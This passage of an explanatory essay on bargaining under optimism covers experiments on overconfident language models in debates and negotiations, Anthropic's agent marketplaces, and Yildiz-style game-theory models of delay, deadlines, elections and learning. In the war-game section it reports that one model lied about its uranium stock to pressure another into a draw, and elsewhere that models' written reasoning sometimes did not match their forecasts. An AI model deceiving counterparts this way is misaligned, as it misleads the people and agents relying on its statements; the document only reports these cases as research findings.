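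One side has to win each debate, so the average forecast of a well-calibrated group would be 50%. The models began at 72.9% and rose to 77.7% after the rebuttals and 83.3% at the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished above 75%. Prasad and Nguyen also ran three versions in which each model debated a copy of itself. They told the models that their opponent was equally capable, and in one version that their chance of winning was exactly 50%. The forecasts convert directly into optimism:

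| Who debated | Average chance, start | Average chance, end | y, start | y, end | Both sides above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 0.46 | 0.67 | 61.7% |
| Copies of the same model | 64.1% | 75.2% | 0.28 | 0.50 | 35.0% |
| Copies that saw each other's forecasts | 63.5% | 74.2% | 0.27 | 0.48 | 33.3% |
| Copies told their chance was 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0% |

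These disagreements are large by the standards of the contract-zone test. If two parties had a y of 0.46 in a lawsuit, they could settle only if a trial would cost them at least 46% of the claim. With the y measured at the end of the debates, a trial would have to cost them at least 67%. The rise is especially worrying for negotiations, because exchanging arguments is supposed to bring the parties closer together.

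Making the forecasts public barely changed them. If the models had been exaggerating to intimidate their opponents, they should have given higher figures when the opponents could see them, but the public and private forecasts both started at about 64%. Posturing therefore doesn't seem to explain the overconfidence. This offers some reassurance about asking AI models for forecasts in private, though their written reasoning sometimes didn't match the number they gave.

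Prasad and Nguyen's design leaves some room for both sides to reasonably claim more than a 75% chance of winning, though they call this logically impossible. Each model made its forecast after writing a speech that its opponent hadn't yet answered, and without seeing the opponent's speech from the same round. If both had just written unusually good speeches, each could reasonably expect to win. Across many debates, however, these cases should be balanced by others in which both wrote poor speeches, so private information can explain a few pairs of high forecasts but not an average of 73%.

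The wording of the question may have raised the figures. The prompts told the models to treat their forecasts as bets in dollars, but a sensible bet can differ from the probability of winning. Somebody with a 60% chance of winning at even odds would make the most money on average by betting everything. The models can't have followed this logic closely, because their average answer dropped to exactly 50 when the prompt stated a probability of 50%. One of them, o3-mini, answered 50 every time and may have been repeating the number in its instructions without judging its own speech any differently. The rise to 57% over the debate suggests that such a correction wears off.

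People are overconfident in debates too. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study of college debaters who on average gave themselves a 65% chance of winning. The debaters' forecasts varied far more than the models', which suggests that the debaters adjusted more to the particular debate. Neither a model's size nor whether it was built for step-by-step reasoning predicted how overconfident it was. But all ten models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to the much stronger models in use at the end of 2026.

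AI agents are in one respect easier to question than people, because a researcher can copy an agent partway through a negotiation, ask the copy what it expects, and let the original continue unaffected by the question. The researcher can also ask many copies the same question in different words. If the answers depend mostly on the wording, they are of little use for calculating y.

### Inferring beliefs from what agents do

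Most experiments on AI negotiation record only offers and outcomes, so researchers have to infer the parties' beliefs from their behavior. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models negotiate the price of a house, with the same model playing both buyer and seller in each negotiation. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. People given the same task usually settled at about $230,000.

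The researchers then told the models how strong each side's position was, by changing its alternatives to a deal and the time pressure it faced. The opening offers took almost no notice. Sellers in a weak position still opened at the top of the range, and buyers in a strong one opened at the bottom whether or not they needed to. When the models also had details of the house and its neighbourhood, the median prices were as follows:

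| Model | Strong seller | Weak seller | Strong buyer | Weak buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | $235,000 | $235,000 | $235,000 | $235,000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 | $225,000 | $225,000 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $232,500 | $232,500 | $230,000 | $233,800 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $235,000 | $235,000 | $233,800 |

A stronger seller should get a higher price, and a stronger buyer should pay less. Only GPT-4.1-mini's prices changed as expected, and only for buyers. With o4-mini, sellers did better when they were weak. GPT-4.1-nano held out longer as the stronger side in these negotiations, but Shah and colleagues found the opposite when they removed the background details.

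The models did not necessarily misjudge their own strength. A weak seller who understands her position may still open high to leave room for concessions, and some of the alternatives may have been too poor to affect the price. The models' handling of time pressure is harder to explain, since a party that loses more by waiting should settle for less. They may have understood their position and failed to act on it, or never taken it into account. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would have to ask the models what price they expected.

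Ignoring their strength did not necessarily stop the models from agreeing, since all of these median prices are within the contract zone. If both sides expect a price of $225,000 regardless of who is stronger, they will be wrong about bargaining power but will have no trouble making a deal.

Refusals are even harder to interpret than offers. Ricci (2026), in *Age of LLM*, had 15 more recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, play 54 matches of a war game. Each player tries to destroy the other's base while seeing only part of the map, and can send messages and propose a settlement at any time. The models sent 1,804 messages but agreed on almost nothing:

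| Proposal | Made | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Peace, which ends the match as a draw | 14 | 1 |
| Ceasefire for three turns | 46 | 3 |
| Ultimatum demanding surrender | 59 | 3 |

The scoring could explain why both sides fought on, even if they weren't extremely optimistic about winning. A win was worth 3 points, a draw 1 and a loss nothing, so, as Ricci points out, a player with a good chance of winning should refuse peace. The scoring also makes peace a poor deal for the two players together. Leaving aside later draws, a player whose chance of winning is p expects 3p points from fighting on, so it should accept peace only if p is below one-third. If the players' beliefs are compatible, their chances add up to 1, so at least one of them has a chance of one-half or more and will refuse. Both would want peace only if they were pessimistic, with a y of about −0.33 or lower.

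A ceasefire was risky for a different reason. It stopped ordinary attacks but still allowed a nuclear launch, though a launch then required more uranium, so a player who accepted a ceasefire gave its opponent three safe turns to prepare. Well-calibrated players might therefore have accepted just as rarely, so the low acceptance rates don't show that the models overrated themselves.

The ultimatums could be a better test. A player who surrendered to one received half a point, so refusing made sense only if its chance of winning was above one in six. Ricci has published recordings of every match. If the players who refused ultimatums won fewer than one match in six, they lost points by fighting on, and overconfidence would be a plausible reason.

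Messages are an unreliable guide to beliefs, as the only peace agreement shows. DeepSeek V4 Pro told GLM 5.2 that it had 25 units of uranium, enough for a nuclear launch, and demanded a draw. It actually had 24. GLM 5.2, which had only 11, judged the threat credible and accepted. Anyone who took DeepSeek's message at face value would have slightly overestimated its strength.

Agents may also refuse a deal because of how the other side behaves. GlobeNewswire's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes a competition, organised by MIT researchers, in which AI agents designed by people from over 40 countries held more than 180,000 negotiations. One designer told an agent to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. Other agents routinely walked away from it, so it often got no deal. Anyone who inferred expectations from these refusals would conclude that the other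 agents had overrated their alternatives, but they may only have been reacting to the tactics.

### Agents that bargain on behalf of people

When an agent bargains for a person, there are two sets of beliefs to measure, the person's and the agent's. The person may decide whether to use the agent, what limits to set and whether to approve the deal, while the agent decides what to offer. Either can be wrong about how strong their side is.

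Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested such agents with real goods. The company, which makes the Claude models, gave 69 of its employees $100 each and had Claude interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then traded without human involvement. In the version of the market that counted, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One deal was for a snowboard identical to one the buyer already owned.

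Anthropic ran the market four times. In two of the runs, it secretly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20. People with Opus also completed about two more deals. In one pair of runs, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38 and Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65.

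The people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both parties, they rated their deals at 4.06, compared with 4.05 for those with Opus. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the result of the Opus run and 11 preferred the Haiku run, a split that chance could easily produce. With so few people, the survey could have missed a modest difference in satisfaction. It also measured only how people felt about their deals afterward, not what they had expected to get or how strong they thought their agent was.

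If neither side knows whose agent is better, both may expect half of the surplus. Then y is zero, so the difference in skill doesn't cause a stall, and the better agent gets more. But suppose only the side with the stronger agent finds out, and it raises its expectation to 60% while the other side still expects 50%. Then y is 0.10, which is almost the largest disagreement that would allow a deal in the earlier example with a discount factor of 0.9.

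Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled sequel in which employees in six offices used agents to exchange books. After a five-minute chat with its owner, each agent ranked ten books by how much the owner would like them. The agents put 61% of the pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing, which Anthropic considers surprisingly good for such a short conversation. Anthropic concluded that the market's shortcomings came mostly from what the agents didn't know about their owners. An agent that doesn't know how much its owner wants a deal can't accurately report what the owner would lose by refusing one. A researcher should therefore ask both the owner and the agent, and compare their answers before comparing the two sides.

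Instructions made less difference than people might expect. In Project Deal, telling sellers' agents to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices after Anthropic accounted for these sellers' higher asking prices. Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön* reports that in Project Swap, with 201 participants, ruthless instructions improved an agent's result by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and replacing Haiku with Opus improved it six times as much. Someone who has told an agent to drive a hard bargain could easily overestimate what it will achieve, because they can see the instructions but not how well the agent bargains.

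Researchers at Yale have since analysed 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models to find out which does best and why. According to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), the university's announcement named neither the models nor the winner. Such a ranking could help the parties form realistic expectations, provided both sides know which models are negotiating and trust the results.

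For AI agents, the evidence on beliefs and on bargaining still comes from separate experiments. Prasad and Nguyen asked models how likely they were to win, but gave them no chance to settle. Shah, Ricci and the Project Deal team watched agents bargain, but didn't measure what they expected beforehand. A version of the Texas experiment could connect the two. Researchers would give a pair of agents the same case file, ask copies of each to forecast the award, and then let the originals negotiate with a known cost of delay. They would tell some agents their role before they read the file and others only afterwards, to test whether biased forecasts make AI agents fail to settle, as they do with people.

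## Finding when two parties settle if their beliefs stay fixed

Two optimists who can't agree today may still settle later. We can predict when by using backward induction to check whether a deal is possible in each round. Yildiz did this in *Bargaining without a Common Prior* for two parties who disagree about who will make the offers. Both know how far they disagree, and neither changes its estimates between rounds.

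In his main example, each party is certain that it will make every remaining offer, so y is 1, the highest value possible for two parties. If δ is 0.6 and there are only two dates on which they can agree, each expects to take the whole surplus on the second date, so each needs at least 0.6 to agree on the first. The surplus is only 1, so they can't both get 0.6, and they wait.

With four dates, whoever proposes on the last one takes everything. On the third, each party again demands 0.6, so there is no deal. On the second, refusing means waiting two more rounds, when the whole surplus will be worth 0.36. A responder would therefore accept 0.36, leaving the proposer 0.64. On the first date, each party is sure that it will propose on the second and get 0.64, which is worth 0.384 a round earlier. These demands total 0.768, less than the surplus of 1, so the parties agree at once.

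The parties are equally optimistic in both games. With two dates, proposing on the second date raises a party's share from 0 to 1. With four dates, it raises the share only from 0.36 to 0.64, because the responder also expects to get everything at the end and won't accept less than 0.36. That gain is too small to be worth waiting for.

### Working backward with the perceived pie

The same method works for any discount factor and any level of optimism. Let S(t) be the perceived pie in round t, the sum of what the two parties expect at the start of that round. A deal is possible in round t only if δS(t+1) is no more than 1. If it is more than 1, the parties wait, and

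S(t) = δS(t+1).

If a deal is possible, each party's expectation follows the earlier rule, V = p(1 − δS′) + δV′. Adding this up over the two parties, whose recognition probabilities sum to 1 + y, gives

S(t) = 1 + y(1 − δS(t+1)).

Suppose each party gives itself a 70% chance of making each offer, so y is 0.4, and δ is 0.9. Starting from the last round:

| Rounds left after this one | What the two expect from waiting, in today's value | Is a deal possible? | Perceived pie |
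|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Yes | 1.400 |
| 1 | 1.260 | No | 1.260 |
| 2 | 1.134 | No | 1.134 |
| 3 | 1.021 | No | 1.021 |
| 4 | 0.919 | Yes | 1.033 |
| 5 | 0.929 | Yes | 1.028 |
| 6 | 0.925 | Yes | 1.030 |

If the negotiation has four rounds, three remain after the first, and the parties wait until the last round to settle. By then they have lost 27% of the surplus. If it has five rounds, they settle in the first and lose nothing.

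In a long negotiation the perceived pie approaches (1 + y)/(1 + δy), which is 1.029 here, and a party with recognition probability p expects p/(1 + δy). Each party believes it will make 70% of the offers but expects only 51% of the surplus, because it knows the other party is just as confident and will also hold out for a good share. Yildiz calls this the bad news that comes with lasting optimism.

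A party still gains by being more optimistic, provided the other party knows about its optimism. If one party's estimate rises from 70% to 80%, the share it expects rises from 51% to 55%, and the share the other party expects falls to 48%.

### The immediate agreement theorem

In the table, a deal is possible whenever at least four rounds are left. Yildiz proved that this pattern is general, using a short lemma: if y is not negative and S(t+1) is between 1 and 1/δ, then S(t) is in that range too. The reason is that the rent, 1 − δS(t+1), can then be no more than 1 − δ. With two parties y can't exceed 1, so S(t) is between 1 and 2 − δ. And 2 − δ is never more than 1/δ, because δ(2 − δ) equals 1 − (1 − δ)², which is at most 1. (With three or more parties y can exceed 1, and Ali shows that delays can then return.)

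The perceived pie also has to enter this range. In the last round it is 1 + y, which may be too high. As we go backward, each round without a deal multiplies it by δ. When it first drops to 1/δ or below, it is still above 1, because it is δ times a number greater than 1/δ. The lemma then applies, so a deal is possible in every earlier round.

The gap before the end depends on δ. The perceived pie can't exceed 2, so only a limited number of rounds in a row can fail. With δ = 0.9 the limit is six, even if both parties are certain of making every offer. This limit implies Yildiz's immediate agreement theorem. Two parties with this discount factor settle today if they expect to remain optimistic for at least the next eight rounds, however optimistic they are. If there is no last round and y is never negative, they settle in the first round whatever the discount factor.

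This result was surprising because economists had blamed delay on optimism. Their models had only two dates, one for bargaining and one for a verdict, and Yildiz argues that their conclusion depended on this artificial assumption. Babcock and Loewenstein had described people who recognise bias in others but not in themselves. In Yildiz's model, two such people would settle at once if they expected the bias to last. He adds in his survey that optimism may still matter, but that a large amount of it is not enough to cause a delay.

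The theorem is consistent with the evidence from lawsuits and the Texas experiment because it covers optimism about a party's share of a later deal, which the other party must also accept. The parties in those cases were optimistic about what a judge would award, and a plaintiff can collect a judgment without the defendant's consent.

The analysis requires the parties to think many rounds ahead. It also seems odd that negotiators who disagree over the odds of the lottery would predict each other's behaviour perfectly, and Yildiz accepts that this combination is hard to justify in general. In this game, however, the parties don't need to start with correct predictions. Each can rule out the strategies that a sensible opponent would never use, then those that make no sense once the first group is gone, and so on until only one outcome is left.

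### Why optimists wait for a deadline

A nearby deadline changes the result, because the last proposer takes the whole surplus and each party is confident of being that proposer. With k rounds left after the current one, they prefer to wait for the last if

δᵏ(1 + y) > 1.

In the four-round example, k is 3 and the left side of the condition is 1.02. The condition also implies that the parties won't wait if they would lose more than y/(1 + y) of the surplus by doing so. This limit is 29% when y is 0.4, and 50% when both parties are certain of making the last offer.

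Both parties know from the first round that they will wait until the last. The delay is wasteful by their own estimates, unlike the trials in the contract-zone model. In the four-round example, each party expects to get 0.7 of a surplus that will have shrunk to 0.729, which is about 0.51. If they agreed to let the next round's proposer take everything, each would expect 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.63. But in this game they can propose only fixed divisions, so they can't make that bet.

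A deadline is an extreme case of a sudden drop in optimism. After the deadline, neither party expects to make an offer, so y is −1. Yildiz proved that the parties will also settle immediately if, over a long enough period, y never falls by more than (1 − δ)/δ from one round to the next, which is about 0.11 when δ = 0.9.

Last-minute deals are common, a pattern economists call the deadline effect. Simsek and Yildiz (2016), in *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining*, give the example of the American debt ceiling. On July 31, 2011, Republican and Democratic leaders agreed to raise it, three days before the Treasury might have defaulted. Alvin Roth and colleagues found the same pattern in laboratory experiments in 1988. But other theories also predict it. For example, a negotiator may hold back an offer until the other side has no time to reply, or the parties may have private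 information. A last-minute deal is therefore weak evidence that the parties were optimistic.

### When the surplus can grow, and when offers come quickly

Yildiz's theorem assumes that the surplus shrinks at a steady rate. Ortner (2012), in *Optimism, Delay and (In)Efficiency in a Stochastic Model of Bargaining*, let the size of the surplus vary at random and found that even lasting optimism can then cause wasteful delay.

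Take δ = 0.6 again, with both parties certain that they will make every future offer. The surplus is 0.5 today, and in each later round it has a 50% chance of rising to 1 and staying there. Someone who owned all of it would take the 0.5 now, because waiting for the rise is worth only 0.43 on average. The two parties wait, however, because each expects to be the proposer when the surplus reaches 1. They will settle at once then, and the proposer will get 0.625, so each values waiting at 0.268. Together they want about 0.54, more than the 0.5 available today.

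In Ortner's example, only optimism about who will propose when the surplus is large can cause this waste, because the parties don't settle while the surplus is small.

The waste disappears if the parties can make offers very quickly. Suppose a fixed surplus loses 10% of its value each month, and both parties are certain of making every future offer. If they exchange offers once a month, the proposer gets 0.526, and the shares they expect add up to 1.053. If they exchange offers daily, the proposer gets 0.501 and the total is 1.002. The proposer can claim only what would be lost by waiting for the next offer, and very little is lost in a day. The parties may still disagree completely about who will propose, but proposing adds very little to a party's share.

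Ortner found two exceptions, in which proposing remains valuable even when rounds are very short. If a large surplus lasts for only one round, the responder loses it by refusing, however soon the next round comes. If the proposer tends to keep the right to propose for some time, the responder may wait a long time for its own turn.

Frequent offers also undermine the simple account of the deadline effect. That account requires both parties to know exactly when the deadline falls, so that there is a last round in which refusing an offer means losing the whole surplus. If offers are frequent and the deadline could fall at any moment in the next month, refusing one offer carries only a small risk of losing the surplus. The proposer therefore has only a small advantage in each round, and the optimists settle immediately. Simsek and Yildiz consider this a serious problem for the theory, because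 real deadlines are often uncertain. The Treasury can't predict exactly when it will reach the debt limit, and litigants rarely know when a court will rule.

### Power that lasts

The difficulty comes from picking the proposer by a fresh lottery every day, which means that a party's power today has no bearing on its power tomorrow. Simsek and Yildiz instead assume that bargaining power is durable. It stays at its current level, which both parties can see, until an important event resets it. The parties agree on how often such events happen, but each thinks the next one will probably favour its own side. The balance of power next week will most likely be what it is now, so they can disagree a great deal only about more distant times, such as next year.

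For example, a union and a firm may be waiting for a new labour law. Once it passes, their relative power will stay the same for years, so they will immediately divide the surplus in line with that power. Before then, each side expects to get three-quarters of the power from the law on average, so y is 0.5. If a surplus of 1 on the day the law passes is worth more than two-thirds today, each side can expect more than half by waiting, so they won't settle. Optimists hold out when they expect power to become more durable soon, which Simsek and Yildiz call the durability effect.

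How much current power counts in a deal depends on how long it lasts compared with how costly it is to wait. Let r be the rate at which the surplus loses value and λ the rate at which important events occur, and write ρ for r/λ. If these rates are constant and offers are frequent, the parties settle at once, and a party's current power has a weight of

ρ/(ρ + 1 + y)

in its share, where y is now the parties' optimism about what the next event will do. Simsek and Yildiz call this weight congruence.

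A deadline has the same effect on congruence as more durable power. Suppose waiting reduces the value of the surplus by 5% a year, events reset the balance of power every five years on average, and y is 0.5. Then ρ is 0.25 and congruence is only 0.14, because the balance will probably change before the parties have lost much by waiting. Now suppose that from some date on, a deadline could fall at any moment and will arrive within a month on average. The risk of losing everything then raises ρ to about 60 and congruence to 0.98. The power a party holds on that date will decide almost its entire share, and each party expects to be strong by then. With these numbers, they would refuse to settle for almost six years before that date and lose a quarter of the surplus. Optimists therefore wait even though nobody knows exactly when the deadline will fall. With a less urgent deadline, they would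 settle sooner and compromise more.

### Elections

An election can change the balance of power suddenly, and the new balance usually lasts for years. Simsek and Yildiz therefore expect optimistic parties to stop making deals as an election approaches and to settle soon after it. Suppose the election has a 50% chance of resetting their power, and y is 0.5 if it does, so their optimism about the balance after the election is 0.25. If power hardly ever changes at other times, they will wait as long as they lose less than 0.25/1.25, or 20%, of the surplus. At a loss of 1% a month, they will go about 22 months without a deal.

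When elections come at regular intervals, the terms of a deal also change over the cycle. The winner gets the best deals right after the vote. As the next election approaches, the loser can credibly threaten to wait for it, so the winner has to offer more. Close to the election, no offer is enough to stop the loser from waiting.

Some evidence supports this pattern. David Mayhew counted important American laws from 1947 to 1990 and found that Congress passed 25% fewer in the two years before a presidential election than in the two years after one. In an earlier version of their paper, Simsek and Yildiz (2014) extended the count to 2012 and found a drop of about the same size. In one of their examples, House Republicans were reluctant to compromise with President Clinton on tax cuts in late 1999, and they passed large cuts in 2001, after George W. Bush had won.

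They also tested a more specific prediction, that the delay is longer before an election in which the president can't run. Such an election is more likely to change who holds power, because sitting presidents tend to win re-election. Congress passed 37% fewer important laws in the last two years of a second presidential term than in the first two years of a first term. The drop between the start of a second term and the end of a first was only 14%. But these figures come from 30 Congresses in four groups, and the results are not statistically significant.

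The counts also fit other explanations. In separate work, Ortner suggests that parties delay because a deal could affect how people vote. Simsek and Yildiz point out that this applies only to issues that voters notice, whereas optimism could block a deal on any issue. Comparing prominent bills with obscure ones could help to separate the two explanations. None of these studies measured what the parties expected from the election, so the link to optimism is still an inference.

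### Where else the theorem fails

Even without a deadline or an election, optimists may delay if they expect to leave the negotiation. Suppose two firms are discussing a joint venture, δ is 0.9, and each is sure that a different partner will offer it 0.6 of the surplus next round. Each offer is worth 0.54 today, so together the firms want 1.08, which is more than the whole surplus, and they can't agree. More rounds would not help. In the theorem, a party lowers its expectations because it needs the consent of an equally confident opponent, but here either firm can leave without the other's consent.

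Optimism about an outside option that mainly serves as leverage has a different effect. Yildiz analyzed a case in which one party is sure it will have a valuable alternative in every round, while the other is sure the alternative is worthless. They delay agreement if there are only two rounds but not if there are many.

The parties settle immediately even if they disagree about the risk that a refused offer will end the talks, as long as they agree on who will propose. Each acts on its own estimate of the risk, just as it would act on its own discount factor. They won't learn who was right while they are still bargaining, so neither can hope to get better terms by waiting to be proved right.

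Each party must also know what the other believes. Suppose party A is certain it will make every offer, and B probably agrees but may instead be certain that B will make the next one. With δ = 0.9, a B who expects to make the next offer expects to keep 0.1 then, so it refuses anything below 0.09 today. A can offer 0.09 and be sure of a deal, or demand everything and risk a refusal. If A is more than 91% sure that B shares its view, it demands everything, and the deal is delayed if A is wrong. B's beliefs are private information here and delay is only possible, whereas optimists who wait for a deadline know that they will wait. When beliefs are hidden, each party also has a reason to pretend to be more optimistic than it is, because it gets a larger share if the other party believes it is optimistic.

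Finally, the theorem assumes that the parties don't revise their forecasts after seeing who proposes. Yildiz gives a counterexample in which the first party to make two offers in a row gains a lasting advantage. Until that happens, each party thinks it will probably make the next offer. If δ is high, they refuse every deal while they keep taking turns, because each expects to win the advantage soon. There is no limit on how long this can last. More often, negotiators change their minds gradually as evidence comes in. Yildiz later showed that optimists may then wait, hoping the other side will learn it was wrong.

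## Finding when two parties settle if they learn

A party that is confident of its strength also expects coming events to confirm it. A union that believes the public is on its side expects the next few polls to show this, and expects the firm to offer more after seeing them. The firm may expect the same polls to make the union back down. Yildiz showed in *Waiting to Persuade* (2004) that two such parties may refuse every deal for a long time, each waiting for the other to learn. His theorem about lasting optimism doesn't apply to them because they expect the optimism to fade.

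### How the estimates change

The model is the random-proposer game with two parties and no last round. Both parties think A's chance of making each offer is fixed, like the bias of a coin, but neither knows what it is. They learn about it by seeing who makes the offers. Dates run from 0, and m is the number of offers A has made before date t. Party i then puts A's chance of making any later offer at

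(aᵢ + m)/(n + t).

Party i starts as if it had already seen n offers, aᵢ of them from A, and adds each new offer to the count. Statisticians call this starting belief a beta prior. When n is large, the initial belief is firm and one more offer hardly changes the estimate.

Take n = 5, with an initial count of 3 for A and 1 for B. A gives itself a 60% chance of making each offer. B gives A 20% and itself 80%, so y is 0.4. If A then makes three of the first seven offers, A lowers its own chance to 6/12, or 50%, and B raises its estimate of A's chance to 4/12, or 33%. They are still optimistic, but y has fallen to 0.17. In general,

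y(t) = Δ/(t + n),

where Δ is the gap between the initial counts, here 2. The number m cancels out. Both parties therefore know from the start how fast their optimism will shrink, although they disagree about which of them will have to give way.

On average, each party expects only the other's estimate to change. A expects to make 60% of the first seven offers, which would keep its own estimate at 60% and raise B's estimate of A's chance from 20% to 43%. B expects A to make only 20% of those offers, which would lower A's estimate from 60% to 37%. So waiting looks attractive to both.

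### The settlement date

As before, the parties can make a deal only if the shares they expect from waiting, in today's value, add up to no more than 1. With δ = 0.99, working backward gives these results:

| Date | Optimism | Fall in optimism by the next date | What the two expect from waiting, in today's value | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.067 | 1.0771 | No |
| 2 | 0.286 | 0.036 | 1.0303 | No |
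| 4 | 0.222 | 0.022 | 1.0092 | No |
| 6 | 0.182 | 0.015 | 1.0010 | No |
| 7 | 0.167 | 0.013 | 0.9997 | Yes |
| 8 | 0.154 | 0.011 | 0.9986 | Yes |

The parties refuse every deal before date 7 and settle on that date, having lost about 7% of the surplus. Yildiz proved that there is always one such date, which he calls t*. The parties never agree before t*, they agree at t*, and they would agree at any later date if they missed it.

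Both parties know the settlement date t* from the start, but not the terms. When A has made three of the first seven offers, it gets 47% of the surplus if it makes the next one and 40% if B does. Who makes that offer matters this much because it is evidence about who will make all the later ones. The proposer's rent at date 7 is less than 0.1% of the surplus, so it explains almost none of the difference.

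Whatever terms the parties reach, both would have been better off agreeing to them at date 0. They can't agree that early because each expects the terms at date 7 to favour its own side.

The original paper also gives a formula for bounds on t*, which are 7 and 8.6 for these numbers. Alex Wolitzky later noticed an algebraic mistake in the proof. Yildiz's 2010 survey gives the corrected lower bound, which is about 4.5 here. The wider range still contains the exact answer.

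### Why they settle before they agree

The parties settle before their estimates have nearly converged. Yildiz calls optimism negligible when it is at most (1 − δ)/δ, because optimism that never rises above this level can't prevent a deal. With δ = 0.99 the threshold is 0.0101, and optimism doesn't fall that low until date 193. By then the parties would have lost 86% of the surplus. They settle at date 7, when their optimism is still more than 16 times the negligible level. Yildiz proved that t* is always less than the square root of the date when optimism becomes negligible, which here means before date 14.

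By then, the parties have less to learn from another round. Between dates 0 and 1, optimism falls by 0.067, and each party expects the whole fall to come from the other changing its mind. Waiting for that shrinks the surplus by only 1%. By date 7, the next fall is 0.013, which the parties no longer consider worth waiting for. Yildiz's bounds are based on the same comparison. The lower bound is the date when the fall per round equals 2(1 − δ)/δ, and the upper bound is the date when it equals (1 − δ)/δ.

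The effect of firmness confirms that the speed of learning matters more than the amount of disagreement. In the next table, initial optimism is always 0.4 and δ is 0.99, but the parties need more and more evidence to change their minds:

| Firmness, n | Initial counts | Settlement date | Optimism at settlement | Surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 and 1 | 7 | 0.17 | 7% |
| 10 | 6 and 2 | 7 | 0.24 | 7% |
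| 20 | 12 and 4 | 4 | 0.33 | 4% |
| 40 | 24 and 8 | 0 | 0.40 | None |

With n = 40, the parties disagree more at every later date than with n = 5, yet they settle immediately because neither hopes to persuade the other soon. Doubling n from 5 to 10 doesn't change the delay here, although Yildiz writes that firmer beliefs shorten it. Firmer beliefs slow early learning but leave more to learn later, and the first effect outweighs the second only when n is large enough.

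A party may therefore gain by seeming hard to persuade. Yildiz expects an opponent to give in earlier to someone whose optimism is firm.

### How much the delay costs

In his survey Yildiz calculates that waiting to persuade can cost about 17% of the surplus, more than twice the loss in the example.

More patient parties wait longer but lose less. If δ is 0.999 instead of 0.99, t* is between 26 and 39, and the loss is below 4%. As δ approaches 1, the delay grows without limit and the loss approaches zero. This result depends on how the evidence arrives. In *Optimism and Bargaining Inefficiency*, Li and Wong (2009) studied parties who each overrate their own chance of receiving a disagreement payoff. If their optimism is high but won't last, they wait until the uncertainty is completely resolved, and the loss remains substantial even when they are extremely patient.

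Rapid offers eliminate many of the delays that lasting optimism causes, but they needn't eliminate this one. If the parties learn only from the offers themselves, faster offers mean faster learning, and the delay disappears. But they may learn from events that take time however often they meet. Let p be the time in which optimism falls by half, y₀ the initial optimism and r the rate at which the surplus loses value. Yildiz showed that with very frequent offers the parties wait no longer than

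√(py₀/r) − p,

and settle at once if this is zero or negative. With y₀ = 0.4 and a loss of 5% a year, parties whose optimism halves in a year wait between 1 and 1.8 years. If it takes eight years or more to halve, they settle immediately. They also settle quickly if it vanishes almost at once, so the longest delays come from beliefs that change at a moderate pace.

### Where the evidence comes from

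Yildiz's most literal example is a mediator, the United States, which made its own proposal in the Israeli–Palestinian talks in December 2000. When a mediator's proposal is close to what one side would have offered, it has much the same effect as an offer from that side. The two sides may disagree about which of them the mediator favours, and each new proposal gives them evidence about this. Yildiz also suggests that someone buying a used car from a friend might let the friend look for other buyers first, so that the friend's expectations become more realistic.

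One objection is that people who can learn this quickly should have learned already, since they have lived in the same world. Yildiz replies that the theorems in which opinions converge apply only when evidence can take a limited number of forms. David Freedman showed in 1965 that two people's beliefs usually don't converge when evidence can take infinitely many forms, as it does in life generally. So they may bring different priors to a negotiation and still learn from the few things that can happen in it.

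The single settlement date depends on two further assumptions. Both parties must hold their beliefs equally firmly, or t* may depend on who makes the early offers. Learning must also be fastest at the beginning. If learning will start only in the distant future, optimists may settle today but refuse the same deal once evidence is about to arrive.

The parties can also learn from something not happening. Thanassoulis (2010), in *Optimal stalling when bargaining*, studied a buyer and a seller, of a house for example, who disagree about how likely it is that a rival buyer exists. If a rival turns up, the two buyers bid the price up and the seller takes the whole gain. Suppose the seller thinks there is a 60% chance that a rival exists, the buyer thinks 30%, and a rival who exists would take ten months on average to appear. If none has appeared after a year, the seller's estimate should have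 fallen to 31% and the buyer's to 11%.

In a simplified version that Yildiz works out, they settle when

r ≥ λ(p_S − p_B)V_B,

where r is the discount rate, λ is the arrival rate of a rival who exists, p_S and p_B are the seller's and buyer's estimates, and V_B is the share the buyer would get. The right side is what the two expect to gain from waiting because they disagree. A more optimistic seller can sometimes get a deal sooner. Someone who is almost certain that a rival exists learns very slowly from the rival's absence, so the buyer may give up hope of persuading her. Thanassoulis found that delay requires both optimism and openness to learning, but that even very slight optimism can cause an economically significant delay.

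### Waiting for evidence before a trial

In a lawsuit, a document or witness may turn up and decide the case. Vasserman and Yildiz (2018), in *Pretrial Negotiations Under Optimism*, assume that one such piece of evidence may arrive at any time before the trial. The parties settle as soon as it does. The defendant pays an amount S if the evidence shows that he is liable, and the plaintiff drops the case if it clears him.

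Until then, they compare the cost of waiting with what they hope the evidence will show. Let λ be the rate at which the evidence arrives and c their combined costs per month. In a short period, the plaintiff's expected gain from new evidence exceeds the defendant's expected loss by λyS per month. They wait if this is more than c, or

yS > c/λ.

For a claim of $100,000, suppose that negotiating costs the two sides $1,000 a month together, a trial would cost them another $20,000, and the evidence takes ten months on average to arrive. They split all costs equally and are equally likely to make each offer, so S is $100,000. The outcome depends on y:

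| Optimism | What happens if no evidence arrives |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.10 | They settle at once |
| Above 0.10 and up to 0.20 | They wait and settle just before the trial |
| Above 0.20 | They go to trial |

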